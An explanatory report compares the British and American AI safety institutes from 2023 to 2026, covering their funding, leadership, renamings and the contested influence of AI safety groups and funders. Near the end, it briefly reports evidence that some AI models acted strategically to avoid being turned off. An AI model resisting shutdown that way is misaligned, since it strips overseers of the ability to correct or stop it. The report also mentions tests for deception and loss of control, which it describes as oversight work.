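Trump revoked Biden's executive order in his first week back in office. The order had given the American institute most of its tasks, but revoking it did not abolish the institute, which the Department of Commerce had set up by a separate decision. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, while Christiano stayed, though his appointment had caused the most controversy of any outsider's.

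On 3 June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a "sharp ideological divergence" from the old institute. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called CAISI's main role "more or less the same".

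The tasks Lutnick gave the centre mostly support FedScoop's reading. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, help write voluntary standards, and test models for abilities that could threaten national security, with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as priorities. Lutnick added the task of studying foreign AI systems and searching them for back doors that a rival government might have hidden. He also wanted the centre to guard American companies against what the administration saw as excessive regulation abroad.

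These tasks did not include loss of human control, or discrimination and privacy, on which Kamala Harris had promised guidance for regulators. In Britain, loss of control, the AI safety community's main concern, became a large part of the institute's published research. In the United States, officials kept testing models before release but justified it by the danger from hostile states and criminals. Christiano could still have tested for loss of control under the broad heading of national security, as he could under Biden.

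The centre's access to companies grew under Trump. The institute's first agreements, in 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. By July 2026 the centre was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026).

### Two directors in four months

The centre had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns and within days asked him to resign. The White House had realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns, an AI safety researcher, had published work on how to find out what a language model "knows" when its answers may be misleading, a problem that Christiano's non-profit, ARC, had studied closely.

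The White House seems to have objected to Anthropic rather than to the field. It was in a dispute with the company that year, and in June the Department of Commerce temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company. Even so, his removal shows how a connection that helped people join the institutes in 2023 could count against them three years later.

His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science, where he had held senior posts at the Department of Energy and the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary. In October Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as a vice president (CSIS, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former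 dean of engineering at Purdue University who had just become head of NIST, also took over as CAISI's acting director.

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. By 12 October the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

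That day CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Department of Commerce had shown that the move was needed.

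Two anonymous former officials described the White House arrangement as informal in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. The centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

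Burnham had also moved Britain's institute closer to himself, so proximity to a leader cannot be the whole problem. The institute kept a full-time director and went on publishing, which makes ministerial interference easier to notice. But the difference is one of degree, because the British institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

### Money and staff in 2026

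FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the American centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years.

The UK institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The New York Times wrote that the government had backed it with £360 million, but gave no period. That is about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it probably combines past spending with future commitments. Mint's *AI oversight* reported that the institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million is presumably an award covering several years.

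| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million (November 2026) | $10 million (2026 fiscal year) |
| Staff | Roughly 100 employees (The New York Times, May 2026); more than 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute, November 2026) | "Tiny" (Associated Press, November 2026) |
| Permanent director | Henry de Zoete | None since July 2026 |
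| Parent body | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |

The two staff figures for Britain differ slightly. The New York Times may have counted only technical staff, leaving out the institute's employees in policy, strategy and operations, or the institute may have grown over the summer.

In 2026, the UK institute's budget was nearly nine times that of its US counterpart. TIME had put the ratio at about ten to one in January 2025, just before Trump took office, so the gap dates from the founding of the two institutes and owes little to Trump or Labour. Sunak's ministers could commit £100 million within weeks, while Biden's had to wait for Congress, which first offered no more than $10 million and has not raised the amount since.

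The centre's funding stayed low even though politicians from both parties supported raising it. In July 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The committee had unanimously approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. OpenAI also asked for more money for the centre.

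### Why the British institute proved sturdier

Pay is a poor explanation, because both institutes offer much less than AI companies. British staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many had turned down packages worth millions. Kratsios described the same difficulty in recruiting experts and hoped to attract them for "tours of duty", almost the same phrase some British staff used for their time in government. The overall budget matters more. Paying a hundred people £145,000 each would cost about $19.5 million a year, nearly twice the American centre's entire budget.

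National security helps explain why both institutes survived. British ministers renamed theirs to emphasise security, and Lutnick made national security the main reason for testing models. The British institute has worked with the intelligence agencies and had an interim director from GCHQ. The American centre also has close links with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so such links cannot explain why it has been less stable than the British one.

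Being part of the civil service did not protect the American centre's leadership either. The White House removed Burns within days of his appointment, and NIST's permanent, non-partisan staff, whom Rumman Chowdhury had praised in 2024, could not stop it. British prime ministers have just as much power to interfere, and Burnham used his to move the whole institute. Officials such as Burnikell have given the institute some continuity, but only because successive governments were content to leave them in their posts.

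The founders' connections probably mattered more. Hogarth and Leung knew the companies, the researchers and the ministers, and they stayed through two changes of prime minister. Leung advised a prime minister while running the institute's technology, so the institute had a defender whenever ministers discussed AI. In the United States, Kelly left within weeks of Trump's return, and Christiano had no comparable political role.

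Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a government that already valued the institute would also have wanted to keep its founders. The difference in funding is easier to trace and probably matters most. A large, stable budget let the British institute build a staff able to test Mythos within days, and results like that gave the next government a reason to keep funding it.

### Where the founders went next

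Hogarth gave up a large gain by selling his Anthropic shares. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors thought it might soon be worth $900 billion. He told The New York Times that the decision was not trivial for someone with a mortgage. It is hard to argue that he stayed in government for the money, though the sale did not make him neutral about AI.

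Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the American institute, and Matt Clifford, who had helped to design the Taskforce, joined the company in 2026. Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution while keeping her remaining British posts.

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, while remaining a senior technical adviser at NIST. In September he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself. OpenAI said that his work at NIST would exclude model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI.

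Christiano's recusal deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it means NIST can no longer use its best-known evaluation expert for any evaluations, including the tests of frontier models he had joined the institute to run. He may still be useful on standards or research.

Christiano is still an outsider by the definition used here, because he works for a non-profit and no frontier developer employs him. Yet he helps oversee one, which gives him more responsibility for its conduct than most of its employees have. Sorting people by their current employer worked tolerably well for 2023, when his main tie to a frontier developer was a trusteeship at Anthropic. By late 2026 he held formal roles in a safety non-profit, a government agency and the foundation that controls OpenAI.

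The American government has not applied a consistent rule to such ties. It forced out Burns over a past job at Anthropic. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, kept his advisory post at NIST even after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

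## Who claims credit, and what the public records show

Several AI safety groups have published accounts of their part in the events of 2023, and they claimed a smaller role than their critics have attributed to them. They said they had advised officials, lent staff and changed how politicians thought about AI, but they did not claim to have founded either institute. Public records confirm some of this contact. They rarely show what came of it, partly because British departments disclose ministers' meetings but not those of most of their advisers and officials.

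### What the groups and their main funder said

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), made the broadest claim in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, writing that the organization's grantees had "contributed to" the British summit and Biden's executive order. He named the Center for AI Safety as the grantee behind the extinction statement, but did not say which grantees had contributed to the summit and the order or what they had done.

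Berger also made the fairly modest claim that without Open Philanthropy's earlier work "policymakers would have been slower to act". He reasoned that many grantees had studied AI risk for years and were ready when politicians became interested. He mentioned the new institutes as a sign that governments had become more willing to act, so further grants might achieve more. He left them out of the list of successes that opened his post, which included a malaria vaccine and an animal welfare law. But he had some reason to be modest, because journalists were already asking whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence on AI policy.

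The timing of the funding also makes it less plausible that donors simply bought the change. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, another large donor to the field, collapsed late that year. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks for a while, and Berger wrote that its spending in that area did not rise much in 2023. Governments began to listen just after the field had lost a major donor. Earlier grants could still have mattered, because they had paid people to work on the subject for years.

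The Center for AI Safety (2023) wrote that its statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the UK and the US. It cited Sunak's remark that the government was looking carefully at the matter, and White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre's reply to a reporter who asked about the statement. Her reply is weak evidence, since press secretaries have to answer such questions and she said little more than that AI's risks needed mitigating. The Center did not mention that Sunak had read the statement aloud in his speech announcing the UK institute, which is better evidence.

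The Center also called itself "one of the primary technical advisors" working with the Taskforce on the summit's science track. Ian Hogarth had listed it as a partner, which supports its claim to a role, but he described its task more modestly as contact with the wider scientific community. By then, Open Philanthropy was ending its funding. Its *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) records a final $1,866,559, enough to run the Center for about a year. Berger was therefore counting among his successes the work of a group that his organisation had decided to stop funding.

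GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* is more specific about Britain. GovAI wrote that it had given "extensive advice" to policymakers, written memos and seconded staff to the technology department. The secondments matter most because seconded staff do part of the department's work, whereas officials can leave a memo unread. Former GovAI fellows had also gone to work at the UK institute. This is better evidence that GovAI influenced the institute's staffing and design than that it influenced the decision to found it.

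GovAI claimed much less in the United States. Some of its researchers had helped write the July paper on frontier AI, which experts cited in testimony to both houses of Congress. But GovAI did not join NIST's consortium until January 2024, two months after Kamala Harris announced the American institute, and it was still hoping to hire one or two researchers in Washington.

Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* (2024) lists what the think tank produced but not what effect it had. The entries for March to May 2024, after the institutes were founded, include advice to the technology department on regulating frontier AI and six commentaries on the Cabinet Office's draft assessments of long-running risks. TIME, an independent source, reported that Jess Whittlestone spent much of her time in 2023 advising British officials on the technical details of AI policy. The £4 million in Open Philanthropy's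 *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* apparently dates from October 2024, so it cannot have paid for that advice.

Claims about the institutes' later work are easier to check. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $25 million on projects to build better tests of AI agents, and that the British and American governments were already using some of the tests. These tests help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating a pandemic. Another grantee, Arcadia Impact, had organised software engineers to design evaluations for the UK institute. The institutes could easily confirm or deny that they used a particular test, but nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without Open Philanthropy's grants.

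*Our First Year*, by the UK institute's leaders Ilott and Leung, opens with the summit's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a forecast from Britain's cyber agency and an appeal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, rather than with the outside researchers' work. Jade Leung knew that work well, having written the July paper with several of the researchers. But anniversary articles naturally mention world leaders and Nobel Prize winners such as Hassabis, so this opening is not strong evidence against the outsiders' role.

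### What their opponents said

Opponents of the AI safety community have credited it with far more. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed a $1 billion campaign had manufactured public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy.

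The $1 billion covers many kinds of work, including university laboratories, and Sacks did not connect it to either institute. As evidence of its effect, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show what the donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about.

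Critics on the other side of politics also credited the movement with a lot of influence. Before the summit, McBride wrote in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that effective altruist views had found "strong support" with Sunak and his advisers, a charge similar to The Citizens'. Funders want to show results and critics want to show undue influence, so their agreement that the community was powerful is weak evidence without records of what it did.

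### Ministers' meetings in Britain

Alex Burghart, a junior minister, met Geoffrey Hinton on 18 May 2023 to "Discuss AI risks", according to a single line in a Cabinet Office register (Cabinet Office, 2023). Less than three weeks earlier, Hinton had announced that he was leaving Google. The meeting took place six days before Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies, so at least one prominent outsider had warned a minister in person before then. It is not clear whether Burghart passed the warning on to Sunak.

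The minutes of the AI Council (2023) record another meeting, on 26 April, between twelve of its members and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. The table sorts the guests at these meetings by their affiliation at the time, or by their last affiliation if they had already left it. The figures for 24 May come from the government's joint statement with the companies.

| Kind of guest | 26 April, Camrose | 18 May, Burghart | 24 May, Sunak |
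|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other company | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| University or independent researcher | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety non-profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other civil society | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public body or government role | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Of the three guests from companies in April, one was from BT, one from Faculty and one was formerly of the online grocer Ocado. Martin Tisné of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, was the only guest from civil society. Some of the sorting is debatable. The Council listed Wendy Hall by her government title, AI Skills Champion, but she is also a professor, and counting her as one would raise the number of university guests to three and lower the last group to five.

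The three meetings show that mainstream computer scientists and businesspeople had direct access to the minister for AI two days after the government funded the Taskforce. They kept that access for a time after Sunak turned the Taskforce to safety. On 21 June the AI Council met Camrose again, this time with Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary. Three meetings are far too few to show whom ministers saw most between April and November.

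A complete count would also have problems. In the technology department's register for April to June, DSIT (2023) listed thirteen guests at a quantum computing discussion in a single row. Counting rows would give that discussion the same weight as a private talk with one person, while counting guests would give it thirteen times as much. In the next quarter, DSIT described one set of guests only as "Engineering biology roundtable", so those guests can't be counted.

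The people missing from the registers matter more. DSIT's *ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel, meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) covers ministers. Departments publish separate lists for special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, but the only meetings these include are with senior media figures, as in the Department for Transport's *special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings, April to June 2023*. Such lists would therefore not have shown the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's presentation to Sunak's advisers, Whittlestone's informal advice to policy teams, or the daily work of someone on secondment.

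These gaps would bias even a careful count. A chief executive can ask to see a minister, while a researcher from a small think tank is more likely to deal with officials. The registers would therefore probably overstate companies' influence relative to the AI safety community's.

The UK government's descriptions of its consultations are too general to correct for this. In its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, officials said they had "engaged extensively" with frontier AI companies, other countries and international bodies, and that they also valued the views of academics and civil society. After the summit, ministers told Parliament that they had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders", but they could have gathered all of them after deciding what to do.

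### What American records could show

American lobbying reports and White House visitor logs could only partly test the claims of influence. Lobbyists must report the client, the subject and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, but not what they asked for. The law also exempts written information that an official has specifically requested. Visitor logs show who entered the White House and whom they came to see. They would not show the drafts that RAND staff reportedly sent there while Biden's order was being prepared, or a conversation at the Department of Commerce, where Gina Raimondo chose NIST as the institute's home.

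Internal correspondence would be much more useful than visitor logs. An email could show an official first proposing an institute at NIST, or asking an outsider to comment on the idea. The released documents about Ben Buchanan's hiring do not concern the institute.

Without such evidence, critics have tended to infer influence from the jobs people take. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) pointed out in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Max Katz, a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the senators leading the Senate's forums on AI. Loi and colleagues said that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels".

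This shows only that a channel existed. Heinrich's existing interest in AI might explain both why he took the fellow and why the Senate's leaders picked him. The forums also produced little, and Berger later cited them as an example of how the appetite for AI policy had faded.

### Academic work on the community's influence

The academic literature gives reason to think the AI safety community had influence, but it does not measure how much. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the field as an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and about what counts as good evidence. Governments tend to turn to such networks when they face a new problem and don't know what to do.

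According to the paper, news coverage of existential risk had led policymakers in Europe and America to turn to this community for solutions. That fits Britain in 2023, when Hogarth needed people who could test for loss of control and found very few outside the companies. But the paper's account does not establish what ministers would have done without the community. They might have asked the AI Council or the companies, and still founded an institute.

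*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) reports a discussion whose participants counted the growing number of safety institutes among the community's successes. They thought the community had succeeded because policymakers like numbers, which AI evaluations produce. They also thought it had offered practical measures that governments could add to existing rules.

The second explanation fits the British record well, since ministers adopted the proposals that needed only money and the companies' consent. The first is partly circular, because the participants' example of a persuasive evaluation framework was the UK institute's own, which cannot have helped create the institute. ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 would have been a better example. The participants discussed why the community had succeeded without testing whether it had.

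Before ChatGPT was released, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, along with people from civil society and the private sector, for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. Scepticism was one of the four main themes they found, so at the beginning of the decade advocates still faced doubt among the officials they most needed to persuade. The study ended too early to show what, if anything, changed those officials' minds.

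### Belfield's doubt

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a paper by Haydn Belfield, suggests that he thought advocates could sometimes persuade a government to create a new public body. He wrote that AI researchers had proposed and campaigned for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British government announced in 2017, though that claim rests on a footnote and the centre advised on ethics rather than testing models. He was not dismissing advocacy in general when he later said that the world had got worse and that he was not sure advocates had got any better at petitioning governments.

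Two of the groups that claimed some credit provided evidence for his doubt. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had awakened "quite abruptly" to what AI might do. Years of persuasion would more likely have changed their minds gradually. Berger admitted that the scale of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, so it probably had not planned the surge.

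Events in 2024 complicate Belfield's explanation, because political interest in AI safety fell while the dangers and the advocates' resources grew. By Berger's account, governments were less interested in AI safety policy than in 2023, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before release. Yet AI models were improving quickly, and there was new evidence that some acted strategically to avoid being turned off. Open Philanthropy had also grown from just over 100 staff to nearly 150. The shock of ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, may have moved politicians more than the underlying danger did.

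The best reply to Belfield is that advocates can matter without becoming more persuasive. A shock like ChatGPT makes politicians want to act, often for only a few months, and in that time they are likely to use whatever people and plans already exist. On this view, the community's earlier work achieved little in 2021 but more in 2023 because ChatGPT had by then forced ministers to act.

There is stronger evidence that outside research supplied the institute's people than that it supplied its plans. According to AISI (2024), the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024, up from the one Hogarth had found in the department. It could hardly have hired them so quickly if nobody had already been working on these problems. Many of the written proposals came out too late to affect the Taskforce's turn to safety, including the July paper and an August briefing on AI risk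 for the government by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre.

Dated drafts of the Taskforce's plans would be good evidence of who deserves credit. If tests for deception and self-replication first appeared when someone from the AI safety community joined or commented, that person probably made a difference. If career officials had already included them, the community's part was smaller, although those officials might have got the idea from ARC Evals' published work.

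Comparing countries would also help show whether it mattered that AI safety researchers were already prepared, because ChatGPT reached most countries at about the same time. If it did matter, governments with few such researchers nearby should have been slower to build a testing body, or should have chosen different tests. Japan had announced an institute by early 2024, but its case is weak evidence because by then it could copy Britain's.
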